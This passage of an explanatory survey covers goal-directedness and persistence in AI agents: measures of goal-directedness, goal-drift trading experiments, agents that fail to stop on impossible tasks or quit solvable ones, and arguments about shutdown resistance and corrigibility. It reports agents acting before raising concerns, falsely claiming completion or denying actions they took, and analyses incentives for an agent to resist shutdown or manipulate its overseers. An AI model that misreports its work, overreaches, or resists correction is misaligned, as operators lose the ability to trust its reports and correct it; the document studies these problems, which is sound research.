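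If the system's goal is unknown, the researcher can try many utility functions and take the highest score. Shah's problem returns if the functions can refer to the system's own actions, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore apply the measure to outcomes in the world, and they say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative.

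The measure was tested in a small grid world with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the edge. Agents generally scored lower the more often they acted at random. Agents that always made the best move scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when they could reach any of four squares along each of two edges. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of purpose because more ways of behaving achieve it.

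A low score on this measure can reflect a lack of skill. In one result, an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the reward it was built to pursue, but 26.1 for the utility function that best fitted its behaviour. This is probably because the model agents rarely make serious mistakes, whereas a random slip is as likely at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else. Tom Everitt and colleagues have tried to correct for differences in skill by first measuring what an agent can do and then comparing its behaviour with the best it could manage.

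### What the score leaves out

The measure does not require persistence. The machine that can only replay a fixed route to room 12 behaves exactly as a perfect delivery robot would while the corridor is clear, so it gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and they suggest that changing those conditions may help to distinguish true goals from spurious ones. For example, if someone put crates in the corridor, the replaying machine would stop at them. In practice, a researcher needs something like Nagel's test to find out whether a system with a high score would still score highly if the building changed.

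The marble also passes. Suppose somebody releases it to the left or right of the bottom of the bowl, and count the direction it rolls as its "decision". It always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. The measure compares the goal only with chance, and the marble doesn't move by chance. Orseau and colleagues' comparison with a simple device suits this case better, because gravity explains the marble's motion without a goal.

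The measure differs most from Cohen and Levesque's account when a goal is out of reach. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. Every way of behaving then has the same expected utility, so the only model agent is the one that acts at random, which by definition predicts no better than chance.

Suppose builders have bricked up room 12 and the delivery robot hasn't found out. It heads for the room, gets round the crates and tries the other corridor. Nothing the robot does can get the parcel to room 12, so its score for delivering the parcel is zero. By Cohen and Levesque's definition it still has a persistent goal, because it has chosen to deliver the parcel and does not yet believe that this is impossible.

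| Case | Score for the outcome | Is it a persistent goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot heads for room 12, not knowing that it is bricked up | Zero | Yes |
| Singh idly wants Helmut Kohl to be on top of Everest | Zero | Yes, if he keeps the wish until he believes it fulfilled or impossible |
| A machine replays a fixed route along a clear corridor | Maximum | No, because it has no beliefs or choices |
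| A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl | Maximum | No, for the same reason |

The score works better for Singh's wish, because Singh does nothing that could get Kohl up the mountain. It works less well for the robot, whose zero reflects a fact about the building rather than about the robot. Suppose the room is open on one day in a million, and the robot cannot tell whether it is open until it arrives. Going the right way then makes a tiny difference to the expected utility. Since the size of the utilities does not affect the score, a robot that always goes the right way gets the maximum, but the same robot would get zero for the same behavior if the room were never open.

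A researcher could score the robot for reaching the *door* of room 12, which it can affect. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one, provided the researcher tries every utility function over each. The researcher would then detect the robot's striving but attribute it to the wrong goal, because this robot would look for another way in after reaching the door instead of stopping there, as it would if it wanted only to be at the door.

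MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and say a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, a score of zero means the delivery can provide no evidence about what the robot wants, and this doesn't contradict Cohen and Levesque. To learn what the robot wants, an observer would have to look at its beliefs or test it in another building.

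### Can anyone measure it objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples target the details of the measure. They argue that if the grid contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They know about the proof that the score is zero in such cases, but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

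This reply is weak because if zero is the only possible score, no behaviour provides evidence of the goal. The definition's real fault is that it is too strict rather than too lenient, since a mouse that searches every corner for missing cheese also scores zero.

They also imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. They argue that whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one formalises "affecting" an outcome. But if both directions are equally good, the only model agent is again the random one, and the score is zero however one describes the mouse's path.

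Their objection about the content of goals is much stronger. For any goal that fits the behaviour, one can add a detail and get another goal that fits equally well. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. In MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment, when the goal area covered several squares, the agent always headed for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the real reward did.

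An experimenter can rule out some of these alternatives with further tests, such as swapping the cheese for bread, or blocking the nearest squares to see whether the agent goes to the others. Each test leaves some possibilities open, but so do most scientific measurements, so this doesn't show that there is no fact to discover.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that very different weights can serve the same goal, so goals have no recognisable signature. They acknowledge that the result may be partly due to the program they used. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a network represents while it is working.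 *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a language model's internal activity as the model moved through a grid, and could roughly recover the positions it represented for itself and its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard give another argument against looking only inside a system to identify its goal. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Its goal then depends partly on its surroundings. The same question arises for the delivery robot if somebody swaps the numbers on two doors. Its program contains "room 12", but the program alone does not determine whether that means the room with that number on it or the room where the recipient works.

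They add that the measure assumes a single agent in a world that does not respond to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, since most AI agents deal with people or other agents, but being hard to calculate does not make the measure subjective.

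They are right that the score depends on which outcomes, actions and surroundings the researcher puts into the model, but once those are fixed, anybody who does the calculation correctly gets the same number. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people don't consider it subjective for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, while researchers have only a few partial rules for relating scores from different models, such as MacDermott and colleagues' result about nearer and more distant outcomes.

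The objection is also weaker for some systems than for others. An engineer can read the success condition in a delivery robot's program and check that it controls when the robot stops. Apart from puzzles like the swapped door numbers, this leaves little for an observer to interpret. Nobody can yet read a goal off a trained neural network in this way, so the researcher's choice of model matters much more. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. For a network, those assumptions should include which disturbances the researcher tried and whether the network stopped once it had succeeded.

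## Do present AI agents hold to goals and stop when they should?

Most present AI agents run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. The model only produces text, so a separate program, the *harness*, turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the model instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output is usually a request to use a tool, such as running a command or searching a database. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. This loop ends when the model's output indicates that it has finished or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

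*Defining AI Agents* collects the leading companies' definitions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The model therefore also determines when it has reached the goal, whereas a Jason program contains an explicit test for this.

### Where is the agent's goal?

Part of the agent's goal is in its instructions, usually in a *system prompt*, a standing message from the operator that comes before anything the user writes. The model rereads this message at every step, along with the growing record of its own actions.

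Training may also contribute to this persistence. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding changes to a program that pass its tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) attributes "over-persistence" to this kind of training, because an agent optimised to finish tasks keeps trying after its attempts have stopped making progress. The explanation is plausible, but the persistence of trained agents does not by itself show that the reward caused it.

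The harness can also supply persistence that the model lacks. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares the same models in two settings. In one, the run ends when the agent stops. In the other, the harness keeps its built-in instructions to complete the work, adds a sentence that begins "See this through to completion", and sends the agent back to work with a reminder, up to six times, if it stops early. Each reminder is labeled as coming from the program, not the user. A model that seems to give up easily in the first setting may look persistent in the second, so tests of persistence measure the model and the harness together.

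### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal while other messages pull them away from it. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm called Apex Capital. Its system prompt gives it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and it has to choose between low emissions and high profits when it picks stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters it receives news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no instruction to change its goal.

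The score compares each run with a baseline run that has no such pressure:

goal drift = share of budget invested according to the goal in the baseline − the same share under pressure

If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline but 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. If it puts more into them under pressure than in the baseline, its drift counts as zero. Arike and colleagues ran every test with 20 random seeds on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

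All four models drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. The models drifted in both directions, so training that left them more inclined to favour low emissions may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it.

Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager told to maximise profits might also give some weight to the stakeholders' views on emissions. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

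In a second experiment, agents first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money to fund a later switch to low-emission stocks. The longer this first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. Drift could mean buying the wrong stocks or failing to sell ones they already held. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grows.

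### Taking over another agent's drift

A follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models, with a stronger prompt and 10 seeds. They also changed the score so that an agent could recover:

goal drift now = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

Scores range from 0, when the agent has invested everything correctly, to 1, when it has invested everything wrongly. Under direct pressure, all the newer models stayed at or very near 0 for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted.

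The newer models did much worse when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, along with the record of how it had drifted. (Some models come in a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it acts.)

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Pressure for 30 steps | Almost no drift in any newer model |
| Takeover from GPT-4o-mini after those 30 steps | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift |
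| Takeover after a 32-step temporary goal and 10 further steps | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps |
| New goal written into the system prompt after 15 steps | Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude switched |

In the third test, most models correctly identified the goal they should now pursue and put new money into the right stocks, but they did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, though one could also call it a bad plan for the right goal. The prompt's wording mattered in this test too, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully after a takeover only when the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget.

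The models that failed the last test showed the reverse of drift. They kept pursuing a goal that their instructions no longer contained, because the record of 15 earlier steps influenced them more than the one changed line at the top. They would have scored perfectly on adherence to the original goal.

Menon and colleagues also checked whether models resist drift simply because they rank the system prompt above later messages. They put a contradictory user message directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift, so obedience to the system prompt was a poor predictor of resistance to drift.

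In another simulation, the agent ranked patients in an emergency room. Its instructions were to put insured patients first, while messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients pushed it to rank by severity. The effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the environment. Low drift is also not always desirable, since in the emergency room the agent that drifts treats the sickest patients first.

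The newest model in these tests was GPT-5.1, from 2025. The tests show that resistance to direct pressure improved quickly between two generations of models, but a weakness remained that testing direct pressure alone would not have revealed.

### Errors of skill and errors of purpose

An agent can also miss its goal because the task is too hard. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by giving GPT-OSS-20B, a small openly available model, a complete map of a grid and asking it to move to a goal square. They compared each move with the best possible one, on grids from 7 to 15 squares across with varying numbers of walls.

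The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance did not change significantly. One would expect these results from an agent pursuing the goal square with limited skill, not from one that merely prefers certain directions.

The agent made a different kind of error when the grid contained a key it didn't need. When it needed the key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In a third layout, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key 67 per cent of the time. An object that usually helps the agent reach its goal can therefore attract it even when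 the object is useless.

The researchers also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. These programs could recover the rough positions of the agent and the goal, and part of the model's next several planned moves. The activity contained more information about the layout and the longer plan before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the immediate next move afterwards. The model's actions broadly fitted this internal map, which suggests that some moves that look aimless are sensible responses to a mistaken map.

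### Can agents tell that a task is impossible?

Tasks with no solution are useful for testing whether agents stop. An agent that reports success on such a task must have taken an unintended shortcut, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 impossible tasks from solvable ones:

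1. They collected tasks that came with a fixed set of tools.
2. They had three strong models solve each task and noted which tools every successful run had used.
3. They removed those tools.

If every successful run of a payment task used the payment tool, for example, the task should be impossible without it. Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and found that 94.7 per cent were impossible, so a few of the apparent errors below are not errors.

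Cheng and colleagues then asked nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. The table gives the results for six of the models, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Model | Wrongly decided to continue | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
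| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

Models that were better at solving tasks were not consistently better at rejecting impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved more of the original tasks than any other model but wrongly continued on more than half of the impossible ones. Larger Qwen3.5 models made fewer wrong decisions, but the largest Llama 3.1 model made more than a smaller one. Models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they failed to stop as when they stopped correctly.

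The models judged in advance whether they could do the task, so these figures measure foresight more than persistence. It is like asking the delivery robot, before it leaves its charger, whether it can reach room 12. The experiment doesn't show how long an agent would keep trying after several failures, which in theory depends on costs and probabilities.

Some of the models may also have known the answers already. Cheng and colleagues looked at 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect the models had memorised these public tasks. It is unclear how common this was, because for every model they report the same number of apparent completions as wrong decisions to continue.

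Having one model plan the task and another carry it out helped a great deal. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8 per cent of tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6 per cent when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Planning forces the model to list what it needs before it acts, which may expose a missing tool. But a system that refused every task would never wrongly continue, so the improvement is useful only if the pair still accepts feasible tasks.

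### Seeing the obstacle and carrying on

An agent that recognises an obstacle may still not stop. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 blocked command-line tasks. In one, it had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. To meet the full standard, the agent had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task itself and give the correct reason.

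The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of the 64 tasks but met the full standard in only 26 of those. In the other 28, it had the information it needed to stop but did not use it properly. Some of these 28 failures may be cases where the agent stopped but gave the wrong reason, which also counts as failing.

Chen and colleagues required the agent itself to abandon the task, because a harness can do so in its place. In one version, the harness checked the computer's state and wrote the notice of abandonment, which would have earned credit on 53 of the 64 tasks even though the agent had written none of those notices. This might satisfy an operator who only wants the work to end, but it is not evidence that the agent can judge when to stop.

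Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found a similar gap across 17 models. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask a question about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models were right on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1 per cent of those they should not.

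On some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had begun work. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the reason had already appeared in a tool's output, and the agent went ahead anyway. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of all runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed they had not.

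The type of obstacle mattered more than its timing. Agents did best when they lacked a tool and worst when their sources conflicted. Cheng and colleagues' tasks all lack a tool, so they test what seems to be the easiest case.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "persistence on seemingly impossible tasks" among four patterns that contributed to a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

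### Working on after success

Agents are also slow to stop when they have succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) followed coding agents as they repaired faults in real software. They saved the code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version to find when the agent first fixed the fault. If the agent first fixed it at step *F* and stopped at step *S*, the share of its steps that came after the fix is (*S* − *F*) / *S*.

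| Model, on the same set of 500 tasks | Median steps after the fix | Median share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |

These figures cover only runs that ended with a correct fix. Much of the extra work was justified, because the agents could not see the official tests and needed other evidence that they had succeeded. Checking the fix, including by running tests, made up 48 to 63 per cent of the extra steps, depending on the model and the tasks. Cim and colleagues calculate how much work an agent would avoid by stopping at the first correct version, but an agent could do that every time only if it already knew which version was correct.

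Still, an agent that continues can undo a correct fix. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached one, the agent later broke it and ended with faulty code. For GPT-6 Luna the figure was 4 per cent, and in another 8 per cent of its runs it broke the fix and then repaired it.

### Giving up on solvable tasks

Other experiments have found the opposite fault. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulated 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering one. A program had checked that the agent could solve every case safely. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each case three times, with at most 150 actions per attempt.

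Of the 1,974 attempts, 1,053 left some of the required work undone. In 744 of these (71 per cent), the agent declared the case closed, while in 219 it ran out of actions. Nearly all the agents that closed a case early had tried to do the work first, since 97 per cent had carried out at least one operation.

Many of the agents seem to have believed they were done. When an agent's final report clearly claimed that the case was complete, the claim was false 32 per cent of the time. The agents saw a description of the case but no list of required outcomes, so they had to work out what remained. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a route that worked, the share of attempts that met every requirement, including the rules on consent and evidence, rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent for one and from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent for the other. These two models had failed mostly because they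 had not found a working route, and less because they were unwilling to follow one.

Agents can also stop early by declaring unfinished work complete or by pausing to ask whether to continue. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents 104 tasks that each required a whole software project. Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished within 100 turns on 49 per cent of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 never made an early declaration. GPT-5 did not declare itself finished at any point on 84.5 per cent of the tasks, and it tended to halt and ask whether it should proceed. Such a question is harmless in a conversation, but it ends the work if nobody is there to reply.

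*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the same thing happened. The model qwen3.7-max had a feasible research task. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written down a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then ran no experiments and wrote that it was ready for its next instruction. A harness like the one in *Unfinished-Bench* would have sent it back to the task.

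An agent may also give up because it reads in its own notes that a step is impossible. The record of a long task can outgrow what the model can read, so the harness replaces it with a summary. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examined agents on long computer-security tasks and found that they stopped sooner, on average, after restarting from a summary that described some step as impossible. Yet in 43 cases with one model and 18 with another, an agent later achieved something its summary had listed as impossible. These agents had inherited a mistaken belief, much as the traders inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift. A summary would do less harm if it recorded what the agent had tried and left open whether the step was possible.

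### Can tuning correct one fault without causing the other?

Chen and colleagues tried to get agents to stop once they recognised an obstacle. They kept the model's weights fixed and used a search program to rewrite the harness, including its prompts and stopping rules. They ran separate searches for command-line tasks and simulated shop tasks. When a search rewarded only correct stopping, the agent met the full standard on a larger share of that search's own blocked tasks. The share rose from 45.3 to 93.8 per cent on the command line and from 42.2 to 60.9 per cent in the shop.

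The gain in the shop did not carry over to new shop tasks. The shop agent, which had been tuned only for stopping, met the standard on 8 of 32 new blocked tasks, the same number as before tuning. Its successes on 32 new feasible tasks fell from 19 to 9. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the larger gain on the command line carried over to new blocked tasks.

Another pair of searches, one for each setting, rewarded both stopping on blocked tasks and completing feasible ones. The resulting shop agent succeeded on 19 of the 32 new feasible tasks and wrongly abandoned none. It met the standard on 10 of the 32 blocked tasks. Each figure comes from one attempt per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 may be chance.

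Obstacles that appear only during the work remained the hardest. The new shop tasks included 11 of these, such as an order that turns out to belong to somebody else. Neither the original agent nor the two tuned agents stopped correctly on any of them, even under a looser standard that did not require the right reason.

Finally, Chen and colleagues gave the two agents tuned for both aims one neutrally worded request to reconsider. In the shop, this corrected 57.9 per cent of the agent's wrong judgements about whether a task was feasible and overturned only 2.5 per cent of the right ones. On the command line, no run in which the agent had failed to abandon a blocked task met the full standard after the request.

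## Does persistence make AI agents more dangerous?

An agent that keeps trying too long usually wastes only time and money. A more serious worry is that an agent persistently looking for new ways to reach a goal has a reason to remove obstacles, which can include a person about to switch it off.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess "will resist being turned off". Bostrom generalised the argument to agents with almost any final goal, since staying in operation and keeping that goal would help an agent achieve it. Richard Ngo's version depends more on the type of agent. Besides planning, he looks for features such as flexibility and sensitivity to large-scale or long-term outcomes. In his view, a goal-directed agent must keep a goal for more than a few minutes, though not necessarily forever, and the whole system must be working towards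 it.

### From persistence to resistance

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, sets out the argument formally. Most goals take time, so the agent has to keep running until it has finished, and its goal has to stay the same until then. People can interfere with both. If the agent regards every intervention as a loss, then:

expected achievement = *X* − *v* × *L*

Here *X* is what the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, *v* is the chance that somebody does, and *L* is what it expects to lose if that happens. Lowering *v* raises the total, whatever the goal is. Clark adds that the agent has an incentive to lower *v* only if it has a way to do so where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

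Suppose an agent has a task worth 100 units and would lose all of them if somebody intervened. The chance of an intervention is 1 per cent each hour. The agent can give up 4 units to make nine out of ten interventions fail.

| Length of the task | Chance of an intervention | Expected gain from resisting | Is it worth the cost of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.9 | No |
| 10 hours | 9.6% | 8.6 | Yes |
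| 200 hours | 87% | 68 | Yes |

The agent is equally persistent in all three rows, but on the shortest task it has no reason to resist. The table leaves out the risk that people notice the resistance and impose tighter controls, which Clark counts as another disadvantage of resisting. If people rarely interfere with a well-behaved agent, complying may be its best policy.

### What else the argument needs

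Persistence is only one of the argument's premises.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps working towards its goal after setbacks | Persistence |
| Somebody may intervene before it finishes | A long task |
| The agent foresees this | Knowledge of the people overseeing it |
| It regards the intervention as a loss | Confidence that it needs no correction |
| It considers acting against the intervention | Willingness to use any means |
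| Doing so is worth the cost | High stakes or an easy way to resist |

The scope of the goal affects several of these steps. A robot told to deliver one parcel will soon finish, and stopping it does little to set back its goal, whereas a robot told to minimise delivery times across a city never finishes, and every recall sets back its goal.

Willingness to use any means is easy to overlook. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the delivery robot prefers only futures in which the parcel reaches room 12. If nobody else could deliver it, the robot prefers no future in which the manager switches it off for good before the delivery. But this doesn't mean the robot plans to stop the manager. A traditional BDI agent chooses from a library of plans, and it will not hide from its manager unless somebody has written a plan for hiding. An agent built on a language model composes its own plans, so its designer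 has no such guarantee. Ngo observes that people often restrict themselves to things they have seen others do, which makes them less goal-directed. An agent could likewise persist in its goal while using only conventional means.

The strength of this incentive in practice is disputed. According to Clark, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards such behaviour. Gallow finds some bias towards keeping one's desires and options open, but would give no better than even odds that the agent chooses to promote its own survival. Clark replies that if a goal requires the agent to keep running, shutdown by definition makes the goal less likely to be achieved, however goals are distributed. This is right, but Clark concedes that one cannot predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

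Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem concerns optimal behaviour, so it may not apply to trained systems. Turner has since warned against assuming that such systems optimise their reward.

### Coherence does not supply a goal

Some people reach the worried conclusion with a different argument. If an agent prefers room A to room B, B to C, and C to A, somebody could charge it a small fee for each swap, and it would keep paying to end up back in the room where it started. They argue that a very intelligent agent would not let this happen, so its preferences would be consistent, one could describe it as maximising expected utility, and it would therefore pursue a goal.

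Rohin Shah rejects the last step because any behaviour maximises some utility function, so a robot that halts whenever anyone says "stop" is as coherent as one that resists being turned off. Ngo came to a similar view. He argues that the mathematics of coherence has substantial implications for real agents only after people have decided which preferences are relevant, and at that point it is simpler to talk about goals directly.

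Shah's objection defeats this argument for expecting goals, but there are other reasons to expect them. He thinks an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed. Developers also write goals into the instructions of current agents, so nobody has to infer those goals from coherence.

Shah also says that people might want goal-directed systems because they are predictable in new situations. A spectator can predict that a chess champion will beat an amateur without being able to predict a single move. By contrast, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* warns that systems that robustly pursue a preferred state can become hard to predict and to intervene on. The two views are compatible if people can predict the outcome a system will reach but not the steps it will take, and an operator who worries about resistance needs to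 know about the steps.

A goal can also be persistent yet narrow, short-lived and easy to withdraw. The delivery robot may spend ten minutes trying every corridor in the building and still turn back as soon as the recipient cancels. The fact that it keeps looking for a way around crates does not mean it will resist people who try to stop it.

### Tying the goal to the user's wish

A relativised goal looks like a way to build such a robot. The designer makes the robot's goal of having the parcel in room 12 depend on the recipient wanting it there, so a cancellation releases the robot from the goal.

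However, Cohen and Levesque's escape condition only *permits* the agent to stop, so a robot that carried on after the cancellation would not violate it. To work as a safety measure, the condition must make the agent drop the goal, as Winikoff and colleagues' failure condition does when the agent believes that condition is true.

The robot must also find out about the cancellation. If it switches off its radio, it never comes to believe that the recipient has cancelled, and it can deliver an unwanted parcel while following its rule. Its designer could add a maintenance goal of keeping the radio on, but the robot might still influence what message the recipient decides to send.

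The robot's incentive to prevent or encourage a cancellation depends on how it values a cancelled errand. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 units and the trip uses 5 units of battery. If a cancelled errand is worth nothing, the robot does better by preventing the cancellation. If a cancelled errand is also worth 100, the robot does better by persuading the recipient to cancel before the trip begins, because it saves the battery. If delivery is certain, a value of 95 would remove both incentives at the start, but the value needed to do so changes as the robot uses its battery.

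This is a central problem in research on *corrigibility*, the willingness of an agent to let people correct it or shut it down. Clark cites theorems by Elliott Thornley showing that, under fairly mild conditions, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even if they have to give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. Hudson's simulated agents both prevented and caused button presses until he changed how they scored their moves.

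Thornley's own proposal gives the agent *incomplete* preferences, meaning it does not rank every pair of outcomes. If it has no preference between an early shutdown and a later one, it has no reason to use resources to bring about either. Clark accepts that such an agent falls outside the argument in *The Veto Variable*, which assumes complete preferences.

A benevolent goal would not necessarily solve the problem. Clark argues that an agent whose goal is human welfare has every reason to keep people alive and well, but may still have a reason to manipulate the few who can switch it off into never doing so. Suppose ten people oversee a system that serves a million, and its goal adds up everybody's welfare equally. Even if manipulation completely ruined the overseers' welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000.

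This conclusion depends on what welfare includes. If everyone is worse off under a system that nobody can hold to account, the loss applies to the whole million. If the goal forbids manipulation outright, the small number of overseers doesn't matter.

### An agent that might be wrong

So far the robot has treated a cancellation as a pure loss. It would value the message if it thought the message might save it from a mistake.

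Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the recipient wants the parcel. A wanted delivery is worth 100 and an unwanted one costs 200. If the robot ignores all messages and delivers, it can expect:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40

If it obeys a manager who always knows which parcels people want, it delivers only the wanted ones and can expect 80. If the manager is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases of each kind, obedience is worth:

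0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 100 − 0.2 × *e* × 200 = 80 − 120*e*

The robot therefore does better by obeying if the manager is wrong less than a third of the time. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the recipient wants the parcel, it does better by obeying only if the manager is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. This kind of deference weakens as the agent becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

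Clark therefore limits the argument for resistance to agents that see no value in oversight as a way to correct their mistakes. An agent can be certain of its goal and still see that value. For example, a robot that is sure it should deliver a parcel may welcome a manager telling it that it has taken the wrong lift. Researchers do not know how many AI systems, if any, fit Clark's description.

### Is drift safer?

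Menon and colleagues see dangers in both weak and strong goal persistence. Other people could pressure an agent that drifts from its goals into harmful actions. The agent might also mistake a means for its end, for example by treating the literature review as the whole purpose of a research project. But the researchers suggest that the harm from deception and manipulation is limited because current agents can't pursue goals steadily over long periods. An agent that resists drift would lack this limit, and they warn that it might also be less corrigible.

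Weak persistence is a poor safeguard because an agent can drift from good goals as well as bad ones. The same pressure that makes it abandon a harmful plan may also make it abandon its safety instructions.

The trading experiments also suggest that an agent can resist goal drift and still be corrigible. GPT-5.1, which resisted drift best, also switched goals when the experimenters rewrote its instructions. Qwen3-235B drifted more easily and did not switch, and Menon and colleagues could not tell whether it had overlooked the new instruction or deliberately ignored it.

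This is only modest evidence about resistance, because the simulation gave the agents no way to stop anyone from changing their goal. A better test would give an agent a long task, a legitimate order to stop, and an easy way to block the order or avoid reading it.

### Rules for failing a task

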